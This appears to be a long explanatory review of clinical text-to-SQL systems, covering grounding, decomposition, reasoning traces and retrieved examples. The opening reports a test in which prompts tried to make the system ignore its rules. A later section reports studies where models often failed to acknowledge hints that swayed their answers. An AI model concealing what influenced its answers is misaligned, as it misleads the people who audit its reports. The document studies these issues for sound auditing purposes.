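The protection against changes worked in a small test. Roy Choudhury and colleagues gave FD-SCoPE 12 requests to modify the table and 10 prompts designed to make it ignore its rules. Even with the initial screening of questions switched off, the system ran no statement that would have changed the data.

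If a query fails to run, the model has one chance to repair it. It may correct field names, values or syntax, but it must not add or remove conditions. No query needed a repair in the published tests, so this rule had no effect on FD-SCoPE's scores.

These checks would not stop the kidney cancer query, because it only reads data, uses valid fields and values, and runs. They might catch "PD-1" in place of "PD1", because the table doesn't contain "PD-1".

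FD-SCoPE does not loosen the conditions when a query returns nothing. Suppose the clinician asks for phase 3 trials of a PD-1 inhibitor in melanoma with more than 1,000 people. The only phase 3 trial of a PD-1 inhibitor in melanoma in the table, trial G, enrolled 840, so the correct answer is that no trial matches. If the system lowered the threshold, it would return trial G, which the clinician's condition was meant to exclude.

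By contrast, the system in *DecoSearch* (Schafir, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats an empty result for a sub-question as a likely mistake, such as an overly strict filter, and the model rewrites the query. If the result is still empty, the model revises how it split up the question. But the model has no sure way to tell a mistake from a correct empty answer.

Grounding makes it safer to accept an empty result. If every value in the query is in the catalogue, a misspelling can't explain why nothing matched. The conditions could still be wrong in other ways. For example, the table might list a large melanoma trial under another label. The main benchmark for FD-SCoPE can't be used to test whether accepting empty results helps, because every question in it has at least one matching record.

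### Effects on accuracy

Roy Choudhury and colleagues tested how much each part contributed by removing it and asking the same 300 questions about recorded fields. The last two columns count the questions that only one of the two versions answered correctly.

| version | exact match (95% confidence interval) | tokens per question | only the full system correct | only this version correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
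| full system | 62.0% (56.7 to 67.3) | 5,859 | | |
| without model-based decomposition | 60.0% (54.7 to 65.3) | 3,271 | 16 | 10 |
| without catalogue grounding | 64.0% (58.7 to 69.3) | 5,703 | 2 | 8 |

Neither difference is clear evidence of an effect. The full system scored 2.0 points higher than the version without model-based decomposition (95% confidence interval −1.3 to 5.3). Grounding seemed to lower accuracy by 2.0 points (interval −4.0 to 0), but that result depends on ten questions. If grounding made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would happen about 11% of the time.

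The test of decomposition removed the model's list of conditions, but the system still extracted conditions with its fixed rules. The comparison therefore shows only that the model's list added little to those rules, not what would happen with no decomposition at all. Using the rules alone took 44% fewer tokens.

*Rethinking Decomposition* (Liao, Gill and colleagues, 2026) did compare splitting questions into sub-questions with leaving them whole, using 100 questions about a database of US bridges. Its system goes further than FD-SCoPE by writing a separate query for each sub-question and then combining them. GPT-4o answered 90 questions correctly when it wrote a single query directly, 85 when it could choose which questions to split, and 86 when it was told to split nearly all of them. Splitting did not improve accuracy for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini either, and splitting nearly every question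 raised its average time from 6.1 to 20.3 seconds.

Reviewers judged 96.9% of the sub-questions valid, so most of the mistakes probably came later. To answer one question, the system had to find the 15 states with the most bridges and each state's rank by average bridge age. The correct query ranks all the states and then selects 15, but the system selected the 15 first and ranked them only against each other. FD-SCoPE is less exposed to this problem because it writes one query, and the order of conditions joined by AND doesn't affect the result.

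It is more surprising that grounding did not help, given how easily a wrong value can make a query miss trials. The benchmark may have produced few wrong values to correct. Gemma 3, which phrased the questions, was instructed to prefer full disease and treatment names to abbreviations. IOTOX also has only 13 checkpoint inhibitor names and 19 cancer types, so a model can choose from a short list.

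Trial names are harder because the table has 95 of them. The zero-shot system was given up to 24 stored values per field, which covered every cancer type and checkpoint inhibitor but only about a quarter of the trial names. In the set of 140 easier tasks, it answered 36 of the 40 questions about a named trial correctly, and FD-SCoPE answered all 40. Grounding should help most with this kind of question, but these results don't isolate its effect, because the two systems differ in other ways and the team ran the removal test on the benchmark questions instead.

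Studies of larger databases do find a benefit. *ClinQueryAgent* (Boyle, Dranfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for health records in England's National Health Service (NHS), where local staff have defined 16,452 medical concepts. In one test, the system was asked to find patients taking each of 100 medicines, identified by brand name. The database lists medicines by generic name, so the system has to match Ozempic to semaglutide, for example. F1 was 0.26 when one model did all the work, 0.51 when a second model searched for the concepts, and 0.85 when the second model could also use an outside medical vocabulary. On 82 questions from real users, however, F1 was 0.68 with or without the vocabulary.

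Nan and colleagues found a similar contrast between large and small databases. On BIRD, whose databases average about 549,000 rows, GPT-4o's accuracy without expert hints rose from 32.1% to 43.0% when their system gave it notes on the stored values and how to use them. On Spider, an older benchmark whose databases average about 2,000 rows, the notes lowered the accuracy of two systems that used GPT-4o by 0.3 to 3.5 points.

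A small overall effect can also be the sum of two large, opposing ones. Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, studied a tool that wrote SQL for a model and also showed it the real table and column names. In one test, removing the tool lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, which was not statistically significant. The team then replaced it with a simple lookup that gave the names but wrote no SQL. Accuracy with the lookup was 24.9 points higher than with no tool and 18.3 points higher than with the original tool. The original tool's way of writing SQL had cancelled most of the benefit of showing the names.

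Grounding shows the model how values are spelled in the table, which should help, but it also commits the system to a particular match, which may be wrong. Giving the model the catalogue without the suggested matches would separate these two effects.

### Seeing what each condition removes

Current evidence supports decomposition in a system like FD-SCoPE more for making queries easier to inspect than for making them more accurate. A clinician who can't read SQL can still read four short conditions and notice that one is missing. Boyle and colleagues use this in the NHS system, which shows users a query's logic in a form such as "Diabetes 2 AND Semaglutide". The benefit depends on whether the listed conditions match the query that runs.

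Separate conditions also make it possible to see which trials each one excludes. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi (2025), in *Generating patient cohorts from electronic health records*, do this for patient records. Their system writes one query per criterion and reports how many patients remain after each step. The same can be done for the kidney cancer question:

| condition | trials left | trials removed |
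|---|---|---|
| none | 7 | |
| cancer type is "Renal cell" | 5 | C, G |
| drug class is "PD1" | 4 | E |
| phase is 3 | 3 | F |
| enrolled is more than 500 | 2 | D |

The final answer contains only trials A and B, but this table also lists the trials the query excluded. A clinician who wondered why the first condition excluded trial C would find "RCC" in that trial's record. The last row would show them that trial D's enrolment figure is missing.

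With thousands of patients, nobody could check every exclusion, but an unexpectedly large drop at one step would still be a useful warning. The separate queries can also differ from the main one. In Ziletti and D'Ambrosi's test, the two methods gave patient groups that were about 90% similar in size. For a simple list of conditions joined by AND, a program could avoid this mismatch by taking them directly from the final query.

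### Rewording the questions

Clinicians won't always use the names in the table, so Roy Choudhury and colleagues also reworded the 300 questions without changing their meaning. They applied each type of change only where it was possible.

| change | questions | exact match before | exact match after | net change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all lower case | 300 | 62.0% | 61.7% | −1 |
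| brand name instead of generic drug name | 86 | 61.6% | 61.6% | 0 |
| abbreviation for the disease | 76 | 59.2% | 60.5% | +1 |
| shorthand for the drug class | 81 | 67.9% | 67.9% | 0 |
| one typing error in a clinical term | 187 | 61.0% | 55.1% | −11 |

Only typing errors made a noticeable difference, with a loss of 5.9 points. The other results are encouraging, but the team that built the system also chose the rewordings, so its alias list may cover these names better than those other clinicians use. The team reported the tests only for the full system. Repeating them without grounding would show whether the encouraging results depended on the aliases or whether the model could already handle the alternative names.

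*SQL2NL*, a method described in the survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), rewrites whole questions with different words and sentence structures, which is a bigger change than replacing one term. Its paraphrases lowered the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model by around 10 points.

Typing errors lower scores elsewhere too. *GLARE* (2026) compares a small model trained for its task with a set of fixed text patterns. When the questions contained spelling errors, the model kept 79.6% of its score and the patterns kept 48.7%. FD-SCoPE kept about 90% of its score, but its test used different questions with only one error in each.

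A lower threshold for approximate matching would let FD-SCoPE correct more typing errors, but it would also accept more wrong matches.

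## What a step-by-step trace shows and what it can hide

For every question, FD-SCoPE saves the conditions it extracted, the approved examples it retrieved, the SQL query and the result. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues argue that a trace like this makes a system auditable, because users can see "which constraints were extracted" and exactly what will run. For a clinician to check a query by reading its trace instead of the SQL, four things have to be true:

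1. The trace lists every condition in full, with its field, comparison and value.
2. The query contains exactly those conditions.
3. Together, the conditions express the question.
4. The reader can tell whether they do.

A trace that lists all four conditions of the kidney cancer query is complete and matches the query. But those conditions don't fully express the question, because they miss trials labelled "RCC".

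Whether readers would notice is something researchers have to test with people. The other three requirements depend on the system.

### Consistency, factuality and faithfulness

A trace can be accurate in several senses, and papers on auditable systems don't always separate them. *Value-grounded schema-graph reasoning for auditable Text-to-SQL in electronic medical records* distinguishes three:

- consistency: the steps match the query
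- factuality: the steps match what the database contains
- faithfulness: the steps reflect how the model reached its answer.

If the trace and the query for the kidney cancer question both give the drug class as "PD-1", the trace is consistent but not factual, because the table stores "PD1". If the model copied the phase condition from a stored example but its trace attributes the condition to the clinician's wording, the trace is not faithful, though it could still be consistent and factual.

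A reader who can compare a query's conditions with the question can audit the query even if the trace is unfaithful, because the database runs the same query whatever the model's reasons for writing it. Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to find the cause of an error or predict whether the model will repeat it.

A query can be wrong even if its trace has all three properties. The model may have misread the question, written a query based on that misreading, and accurately reported both.

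### How VGSG-CoT writes its steps

The paper that makes these distinctions also measures consistency in detail. Its system, VGSG-CoT, answers questions about hospital records by writing a series of steps and then the query. Each step is one of five types and pairs a plain sentence with a fragment of SQL. The examples below come from a question about how many patients had "crnry athrscl natve vssl", the database's abbreviation for a disease of the heart's arteries.

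| type of step | what it decides | SQL fragment |
|---|---|---|
| table selection | where to find the patients | `SELECT DEMOGRAPHIC.SUBJECT_ID FROM DEMOGRAPHIC` |
| column identification | which field holds the diagnosis | `SELECT DIAGNOSES.SHORT_TITLE FROM DIAGNOSES` |
| value grounding | how the database writes the diagnosis | `WHERE DIAGNOSES.SHORT_TITLE = 'Crnry athrscl natve vssl'` |
| join | how to link the two tables | `INNER JOIN DIAGNOSES ON DEMOGRAPHIC.HADM_ID = DIAGNOSES.HADM_ID` |
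| aggregation | what to calculate | `SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT DEMOGRAPHIC.SUBJECT_ID)` |

HADM_ID identifies a hospital admission and SUBJECT_ID identifies a patient, so the last fragment counts each patient once. One written step often covers several of these decisions.

To produce training examples, the team gave a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each question and its reference query. The larger model proposed steps towards the query, and a program kept the steps whose SQL fitted it. This produced 7,129 traces, and rewording some questions brought the total to 8,234. The team then trained two small models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, to write the steps and the query together.

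The larger model could see the reference query when it wrote the steps, so the training traces describe one way to build a known answer. They teach the small models to write steps that match the query. The team did not test whether those steps also reflect how a small model chooses its tables and values.

VGSG-CoT also searches the values stored in the database for phrases from the question. It gives the model up to 12 matches, each with the field where the value occurs. This step, called the grounded evidence module, matters a great deal for accuracy.

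### Coverage and traceability

The team measures consistency with two fractions:

- coverage = elements found in both the steps and the query ÷ elements in the steps
- traceability = elements found in both the steps and the query ÷ elements in the query

Coverage falls when the query leaves out something in the steps, and traceability falls when the query contains something the steps don't mention. Each is calculated separately for tables, columns, values, joins and aggregations.

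Here is a trace in the same style for the kidney cancer question. It omits the condition on trial phase.

| step | SQL fragment |
|---|---|
| Use the table of trials and return each record with its trial. | `SELECT record, trial FROM trials` |
| Keep trials in renal cell cancer. | `WHERE "cancer type" = 'Renal cell'` |
| Keep trials of PD-1 inhibitors. | `WHERE "drug class" = 'PD1'` |
| Keep trials that enrolled more than 500 people. | `WHERE enrolled > 500` |

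Suppose the query contains all four conditions. It uses six columns (record, trial, cancer type, drug class, phase and enrolled) and four values ("Renal cell", "PD1", 3 and 500). The steps contain five of these columns and three of these values, so traceability is 5/6 for columns and 3/4 for values. Coverage is 1 for both because everything in the steps is also in the query.

The results change if the phase condition is missing somewhere else:

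| what is wrong | coverage (columns, values) | traceability (columns, values) | trials returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| phase missing from the steps only | 1, 1 | 5/6, 3/4 | A, B |
| phase missing from the query only | 5/6, 3/4 | 1, 1 | A, B, F |
| phase missing from both | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | A, B, F |
| nothing missing, but the query tests for fewer than 500 people | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | none |

When the steps and the query both omit the phase, they match perfectly, but the answer wrongly includes trial F, a phase 2 trial. The query in the first row scores lower even though it includes all four conditions.

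The last row shows that the measures check columns and values but not the operator between them, so a query with "<" where the steps have ">" still gets a full score. They also ignore AND and OR. If the kidney cancer query joined its four conditions with OR, both measures would still be 1, and the query would return all eight records in the table.

The team took its measurements before a final correction that can change the query. If a text value doesn't occur in its field, a program replaces it with the most similar stored value, provided the similarity is at least 0.75. This repairs many misspellings, but the program could also change KEYNOTE-006 to KEYNOTE-002 if the table didn't contain KEYNOTE-006. The steps would still name KEYNOTE-006, but the query that ran would search for KEYNOTE-002. The system logs every replacement, but a reader would have to check the log as well as the steps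 to find this one.

### Consistent steps and wrong queries

The team tested VGSG-CoT on 1,000 questions from MIMICSQL, a benchmark built from the records of 46,520 intensive care patients. It also adapted the models to Spider, the general benchmark, and tested them on databases absent from their training data. The results are percentages.

| measure | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
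|---|---|---|
| execution accuracy on MIMICSQL | 94.3 | 95.6 |
| traceability on MIMICSQL | 100 | 100 |
| lowest coverage for any type of element on MIMICSQL | 99.95 | 100 |
| value conditions in the steps that name a stored value | 97.2 | 97.4 |
| execution accuracy on Spider | 51.0 | 71.2 |
| traceability on Spider | 100 | 100 |

The smaller model had 100% traceability on both MIMICSQL and Spider, but it answered about 57 questions incorrectly on MIMICSQL and almost half the questions incorrectly on Spider. A consistent trace therefore does not show that the query is correct.

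The MIMICSQL result still means that a reader can rely on the steps to include every table, column and value in the query as the model wrote it. This is easier to achieve on MIMICSQL than on longer queries, since its questions average only 1.76 conditions.

Writing out the steps can also make a small model less accurate. The team trained three versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same examples:

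| what the model wrote | execution accuracy | queries that ran | value conditions that name a stored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| query only | 90.7% | 99.7% | no steps to check |
| steps and query | 87.0% | 97.7% | 88.9% |
| steps and query, with evidence from the database | 94.3% | 98.7% | 97.2% |

Adding the steps lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. The model that wrote steps gave correct answers to 22 questions that the query-only model missed, but it failed on 59 that the query-only model got right. A split this uneven is very unlikely to be due to chance.

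Evidence from the database more than made up for the loss. However, the team did not test a model that had the evidence and wrote only the query. Such a model might have scored higher than 94.3%, so writing the steps may still lower the score in a way the table doesn't show. The models are also very small by current standards, and a larger model may lose nothing by writing steps.

Without the evidence, the model that wrote steps got 130 questions wrong. In 122 of them, it chose the wrong table (59), column (29) or value (34), all of which appear in the steps. A clinician would probably spot some of these mistakes easily. For example, when asked about patients who underwent drug detoxification, the model searched the prescriptions table for patients whose route was "DRUG detoxification", but a route is how a patient takes a drug, such as by mouth.

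Another mistake would be much harder to notice. Asked about patients with bowel obstruction, the model joined the diagnoses table and searched its short titles for "Bowel obstruction". It should have searched a separate diagnosis column in the demographics table. Because the model's choice seems reasonable, a reader could discover the error only by checking the stored values.

### A code with two meanings

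One of VGSG-CoT's own mistakes shows how a trace can help even when the query is wrong. The question asked for the number of patients with ICD-9 code 5771. ICD-9 is an older system of medical codes with separate lists for diagnoses and procedures, and 5771 appears in both:

| list | full code | meaning |
|---|---|---|
| diagnoses | 577.1 | chronic pancreatitis, a lasting inflammation of the pancreas |
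| procedures | 57.71 | radical cystectomy, an operation to remove the bladder |

The database leaves out the decimal point, so the two codes look identical. VGSG-CoT counted patients with the diagnosis, while the reference query counted patients who had the operation.

A number alone would not reveal which patients the system had counted, but one of the steps showed that the query joined the diagnoses table and filtered for code 5771. A clinician interested in bladder operations could see the word "diagnoses" and correct the query without knowing SQL.

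The question is ambiguous about which list to use, so the system's reading was arguably as good as the benchmark's. The trace made that reading visible, but it could also have shown the alternative. The evidence module had found 5771 in both tables and put both matches in the model's prompt, but the step included only the match the model chose, and it gave the code without the name of the disease. Readers would be much less likely to overlook "chronic pancreatitis, not radical cystectomy" than a table name.

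The missing kidney cancer trial is harder to notice. The step "Keep trials in renal cell cancer" looks like a correct reading of the question and doesn't show that the table also uses "RCC". To spot the omission, the clinician would have to know about the second label already or see the list of stored cancer types.

### Conditions missing from both the trace and the query

Suppose a system splits the kidney cancer question into three conditions, misses the phase, and writes a query from those three. Because the system built the query from the trace, the two agree, and comparing them cannot reveal the missing condition. *PremiseSQL* (2026) calls this kind of error "explicit constraint omission", which it defines as a complete requirement in the question disappearing with nothing in its place.

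Clinical systems make this kind of mistake. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that was asked about a patient's current hospital stay but also used data from every past stay. It presented the resulting value as the answer.

FD-NL2SQL has a partial safeguard. The model that writes its query receives the clinician's original question as well as the list of conditions, and its instructions give the question priority, so it can restore a condition that the list omits. The query would then be right and the trace incomplete, as in the first row of the coverage table. This kind of mismatch is a useful warning because the query does not depend on the list alone.

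Cochrane has two people extract data independently for much the same reason. If one copied from the other, their agreement would not be evidence that the data were right.

A check has to start from the question to find a condition missing from the query. *PV-SQL* (Tian and Zhang, 2026) does this with fixed rules. The rules detect wording such as "how many", "top 3" or "more than", and a program then checks whether the query contains the matching SQL. In one example, a user asked for the top three product categories by the percentage of orders from California customers that were shipped late in 2023. The first query left out the year and the limit of three. The check found both omissions, and the model corrected them.

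On BIRD, with GPT-4o writing the queries, the system got 65.1% of questions right with the rule-based check and 61.8% without it. When GPT-4o itself did the checking instead of the rules, accuracy was 59.1%, lower than with no check. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one would probably do better, but the result is a reason to test such a check before relying on it.

99.39% of BIRD's reference queries passed the rules, so the rules rarely require something that a question doesn't need. That figure doesn't measure how many requirements the rules miss. The ten published rule types mostly concern calculations, rankings and comparisons. For the kidney cancer question, they would check for a comparison to match "more than 500", but none covers a trial phase or a drug class.

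Tian and Zhang also estimated how much a complete list of requirements would help. For each question their system still got wrong, they extracted the requirements from the reference query and let the system try again with that list. It then answered 15.7% of these questions correctly. Most of the remaining failures must therefore have had another cause, or the model could not fix them even with the list.

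Another option is to answer the question in two ways. In *DPC* (2026), a model writes a Python program as well as a query, and differences between their results can expose a missing condition. This works only if the program doesn't leave out the same condition.

Tian and Zhang's analysis of failed queries gives a rough idea of how many errors a comparison of trace and query could find. They had GPT-4o sort the failures of six models on BIRD by cause:

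| cause | share of failures | could the trace and the query still agree? |
|---|---|---|
| misread the database | 41.3% | yes |
| misread the question | 24.8% | yes |
| understood both but wrote the wrong SQL | 33.9% | probably not |

By this estimate, about two-thirds of failures could come with a consistent trace. The figures are approximate because GPT-4o's classifications were right in 88 of the 100 cases the team checked, and it's hard to tell from a wrong query what a model had understood.

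### Whether the steps reflect how the model reached its answer

If the steps were faithful, a reader could at least learn why the model left out a condition or chose a particular field. Recent studies suggest readers should not rely on the steps being faithful. These studies used tasks such as maths, multiple-choice questions and matters of opinion, so their figures may not apply to SQL.

A common test is to add a hint to a question and check whether the model mentions the hint when it changes the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied this test to 12 open-weight reasoning models using 498 multiple-choice questions. The models acknowledged the hint's influence in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Earlier tests that Young cites found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025. The rates also depend on how researchers classify the responses.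 Three methods applied to the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Young also searched the responses for keywords. The models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their private reasoning, compared with 28.6% of their answers to the user. A trace written for clinicians is closer to an answer than to private reasoning, so the 28.6% figure may be more relevant.

Whether a model records an influence can also depend on where the influence comes from. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models information about a user's views, for instance on politics, either in the user's message or through a tool, such as a search of the user's email. All 15 models were less likely to record a decision to follow the user's views when the information came from a tool, by 8 to 77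 percentage points. Text-to-SQL systems also give the model material that the user didn't write, including stored values and approved examples, and the influence of that material might go unrecorded in the same way.

Even when every step is readable, it can be hard to tell which steps affected the final answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted models 50 times from each point in their reasoning about maths problems and counted how often the models reached the same final answer. In one case, two steps both read like routine checks for a mistake, but one had no effect and the other raised the chance of reaching that answer from about 52% to 94%.

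*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removes individual steps from a model's step-by-step trace. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, this changed the answer less than 18% of the time. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained to reason, it changed the answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks, and 24% of the time on the sixth, a set of medical exam questions.

Roy Choudhury and colleagues found no clear change in accuracy when they removed the model's list of conditions from FD-SCoPE and kept only the conditions from fixed rules, so the list may also have had little influence on the queries.

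The same caution applies to the saved examples, because the trace records only which ones the system put in the prompt. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues write that users can see which earlier examples "influenced the query", but finding out whether an example had any influence would require removing it and asking the question again.

### Computing the trace from the query

A program can also produce the list of conditions by parsing the query, which means breaking it down into its fields, comparisons and values. For the kidney cancer query without the phase condition, the program would list:

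- cancer type equals "Renal cell"
- drug class equals "PD1"
- enrolled is greater than 500
- a record must meet all of these conditions.

A program writes this list without a model, so the list is accurate as long as the parser works correctly. It includes the comparisons and the AND that the VGSG-CoT measures leave out. If the program parses the query that actually ran, the list also includes any values that the system replaced just before running it. Song and colleagues similarly distinguish a model's stated reasoning from evidence the model doesn't control, such as the SQL that ran, error messages and empty results.

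| | steps written by the model | conditions parsed from the query |
|---|---|---|
| match the query that ran | need checking | match automatically |
| explain how the model read the question | give its stated reading | give no explanation |
| readable without SQL | yes | yes for simple filters, less so for long queries |
| reveal a condition that the query lacks | only if the steps include it | only by comparison with the question |

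The model's explanation and the parsed query condition are most useful together. The explanation might give "renal cell carcinoma" as the meaning of "kidney cancer", while the parsed condition confirms that the query searches only for "Renal cell". FD-SCoPE's trace already combines both kinds of record. A program logs the examples, the query and the result, while some of the conditions come from the language model.

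What parsing can show depends on how much detail the program extracts. *TraceSQL* (Shukla, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses parsing to help predict whether a query is correct. Its program records ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the query filters, sorts or counts distinct values. The ten answers for the kidney cancer query are the same with and without its phase condition, because the query contains a filter either way.

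TraceSQL adds 57 other signals, most of them based on judgements by language models, and a small classifier combines them all. Given one correct and one incorrect query from BIRD, it would rate the correct one higher about 64% of the time, compared with 58% for a specialised model and 50% for guessing. This is far too weak to replace a person's check, but the classifier does provide a record of the evidence behind each rating, which a reviewer can inspect.

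For a clinician, it would be more helpful to see the parsed conditions next to the words of the question:

| words in the question | condition in the query |
|---|---|
| kidney cancer | cancer type equals "Renal cell" |
| PD-1 inhibitor | drug class equals "PD1" |
| phase 3 | |
| more than 500 people | enrolled is greater than 500 |

The empty cell shows that the query has no condition for "phase 3". But a program or language model has to divide the question into these phrases, and if it omits "phase 3", the trace will have no row for it. The clinician who wrote the question can check for this by comparing the left-hand column with what they asked. The first row is harder to judge because its cell is filled and "Renal cell" is a real value in the table.

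## Retrieved examples and expert corrections

Each approved example in a trace is a question paired with a query that an expert has accepted. FD-SCoPE keeps these pairs in an example bank and adds the ones most similar to a new question to the prompt, so the model can follow them. Expert corrections carry over to later questions through the same bank, and mistakes that the experts overlooked can too.

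### How the system finds similar examples

FD-SCoPE's bank held 200 pairs of questions and queries. The system can also search the separate conditions in each question, which gives 987 entries in all. A small language model turns each entry into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Sentences with similar meanings should have lists that point in similar directions, and cosine similarity measures how closely they do:

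- cosine similarity of a and b = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The dot product a · b multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The similarity between (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24 ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), it is 0. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

Roy Choudhury and colleagues retrieve the three best entries for each condition and three more for the whole question. The kidney cancer question has four conditions, so the model could receive up to 15 examples. When the system searches for a condition, it adds 0.15 to the score of any example that uses the same field or value. The similarities below are invented, for the condition that the cancer type is "Renal cell":

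| stored entry | similarity | bonus | score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which trials have cancer type = 'Melanoma'? | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Which trials reported kidney damage as a side effect? | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |

Without the bonus, the entry about side effects would rank first, although it concerns a different field.

Phrases with similar wording can differ in important ways. "More than 500 people" and "fewer than 500 people" probably have very similar embeddings, so the closest example may contain the opposite comparison.

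The DAIL-SQL-style system hides disease names, drug names and other values before it compares questions, so it favours examples with the same structure whatever their subject. FD-SCoPE's bonus instead favours examples that share the question's fields and values. These examples are better at showing how the table spells a term, but their other values also look more plausible if the model copies them by mistake.

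### What an example can carry into a new query

Suppose the bank for the fictional table contains the question "Which phase 3 melanoma trials of a PD-1 inhibitor enrolled more than 700 people, counting original publications only?" Its approved query is:

```sql
SELECT record, trial
FROM trials
WHERE "cancer type" = 'Melanoma'
  AND "drug class" = 'PD1'
  AND phase = 3
  AND enrolled > 700
  AND publication = 'original';
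```

The query correctly returns R8. It also helps with the kidney cancer question, because it shows which fields to use and how the table spells the drug class. But models tend to follow the patterns in their examples, as *DCG-SQL* (2025) notes, and some parts of this query don't belong in the new one. Each row below adds one copied detail to the obvious kidney cancer query.

| what the model copies | records returned | effect |
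|---|---|---|
| only the layout and the spelling "PD1" | R1, R2, R3 | trials A and B, as before |
| the threshold of 700 | R1, R2 | loses trial B |
| the filter for original publications | R1, R3 | loses trial A's follow-up |
| the value "Melanoma" | R8 | returns only a melanoma trial |

The filter for original publications happens to remove a duplicate, so the clinician might not mind it. On another table, the same filter could drop a trial that has only a follow-up record.

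An example can also help a model find a trial it would otherwise miss. If an expert had approved a query that accepts both "Renal cell" and "RCC", a model that copied this condition would find trial C. An approved query with only "Renal cell" would make the model more likely to miss trial C again.

In their instructions for FD-NL2SQL, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tell the model not to copy unrelated values from the retrieved examples, but to prefer the spellings used there, such as "Renal cell". The model therefore has to determine which values are related.

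*MIRA* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with stored corrections. In its example, an old correction made a query count each customer once, include only customers who had placed an order, and exclude inactive customers. A new query needed only the first change. Applying all three would wrongly remove inactive customers and those without orders.

Their system therefore splits each correction into separate repairs and checks every repair against the new question, query and database. On 371 queries from the corrected version of BIRD, it fixed 42 wrong queries and broke 3 correct ones. When a model chose from similar repairs without these checks, it fixed 40 and broke 14, so the checks mainly helped by ruling out harmful repairs.

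Another precaution is to remove the values from stored queries. *MEM-SQL* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with blanks, so the melanoma example would contain only `"cancer type" = <value>`. The model then can't copy "Melanoma" or 700, but it also can't learn the spelling "PD1", so the system stores that kind of knowledge separately. The model may still copy an extra filter, such as `publication = <value>`, and fill in the blank.

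### Testing whether an example changed the query

A list of the examples in the prompt doesn't show an auditor which of them, if any, led to a particular condition in the query. If the kidney cancer query contains the filter for original publications and the trace lists the melanoma example, the model may have copied the filter from that example, or it may have added it to avoid listing trial A twice.

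To test whether the melanoma example caused the filter, the auditor can remove the example, keep the rest of the prompt the same, and run the model again. If the filter disappears, the example probably caused it. The system must not fetch a replacement example for the second run, since that would change two things at once. Repeating both versions a few times guards against chance differences.

*AttriBoT* (2024) describes a more sensitive form of this test, called leave-one-out attribution. It compares how likely the model is to write the same output with and without one part of the prompt:

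- effect of an example = log(probability with all examples) − log(probability without this example)

The auditor could apply this measure to a single condition in the query. If removing the melanoma example lowers the probability of the publication filter from 60% to 3%, the effect is log(0.60 ÷ 0.03), or about 3.0 with natural logarithms. If the probability falls only to 58%, the effect is 0.03. The calculation requires a model that outputs its probabilities, as the Qwen model behind FD-SCoPE did in the published tests.

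With 15 examples, a full test takes 16 calculations, one with all the examples and 15 that each leave out a different one. That is reasonable for a disputed answer but a lot of computation to do for every question.

The test can also miss an influence. If two examples contain the same unwanted filter, removing only one may change nothing, because the model can copy the filter from the other. *ContextCite* (2024) deals with this by removing many random combinations of parts and estimating each part's effect from the results. An auditor who suspects one filter can more simply remove every example that contains it.

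A condition may also remain because the model would have written it anyway. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tries to separate what a model took from the prompt from what it learned in training. One of its rules credits any part of the prompt that accounts for at least an equal share of the total positive effect, which is about 6.7% with 15 examples. If any example has a positive effect, at least one will reach that share, even when the total effect is tiny. The auditor should therefore check the size of the effect as well as the label.

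### How much the examples help

Roy Choudhury and colleagues tested the combined effect of the examples by removing them all. On 300 questions about recorded fields, exact match fell from 62.0% to 56.0%, a difference of 6.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 10.7). The full system got 33 questions right that the version without examples got wrong, while the reverse happened on 15. This is clearer evidence of a benefit than the team found for grounding or for the model's list of conditions.

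The team also tried smaller banks:

| share of the bank available | exact match | F1 for returned records |
|---|---|---|
| none | 56.0% | 70.0% |
| 10% | 56.0% | 70.6% |
| 25% | 56.3% | 70.4% |
| 50% | 57.7% | 71.0% |
| all | 62.0% | 71.5% |

F1 changes much less than exact match, so the examples may help more with choosing the output fields than with finding the trials. When a question doesn't specify which fields to return, FD-SCoPE chooses them partly from similar examples.

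Half the bank gave little benefit, but this is only weak evidence that a bank has to reach a certain size before it helps. If the benefit grew steadily with the size of the bank, half of it would give 59.0%, which is only four questions more than the observed 57.7%.

A more serious problem is that the bank and the benchmark came from the same pool of expert queries. The benchmark questions are edited versions of those queries, so a retrieved example may share most of its conditions with the question, or even be the query the question was adapted from. Clinicians who ask new kinds of questions would probably benefit less from retrieved examples. The shared pool also helped the DAIL-SQL-style and few-shot systems, which used the same bank, but not zero-shot prompting.

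The tests of MEM-SQL suggest how much this matters. Wang, Pei and colleagues built 1,600 questions from 823 verified queries and recorded how each question differed from its source. Their system raised average accuracy across six models from 37.1% without stored queries to 50.0%, but the results depended heavily on the type of change:

| relation to the stored query | accuracy with MEM-SQL |
|---|---|
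| same query, reworded question | 88.2% |
| same structure, different values | 77.7% |
| same link between tables, different filters or calculations | 31.3% |
| part of the old query inside a new structure | 14.8% |

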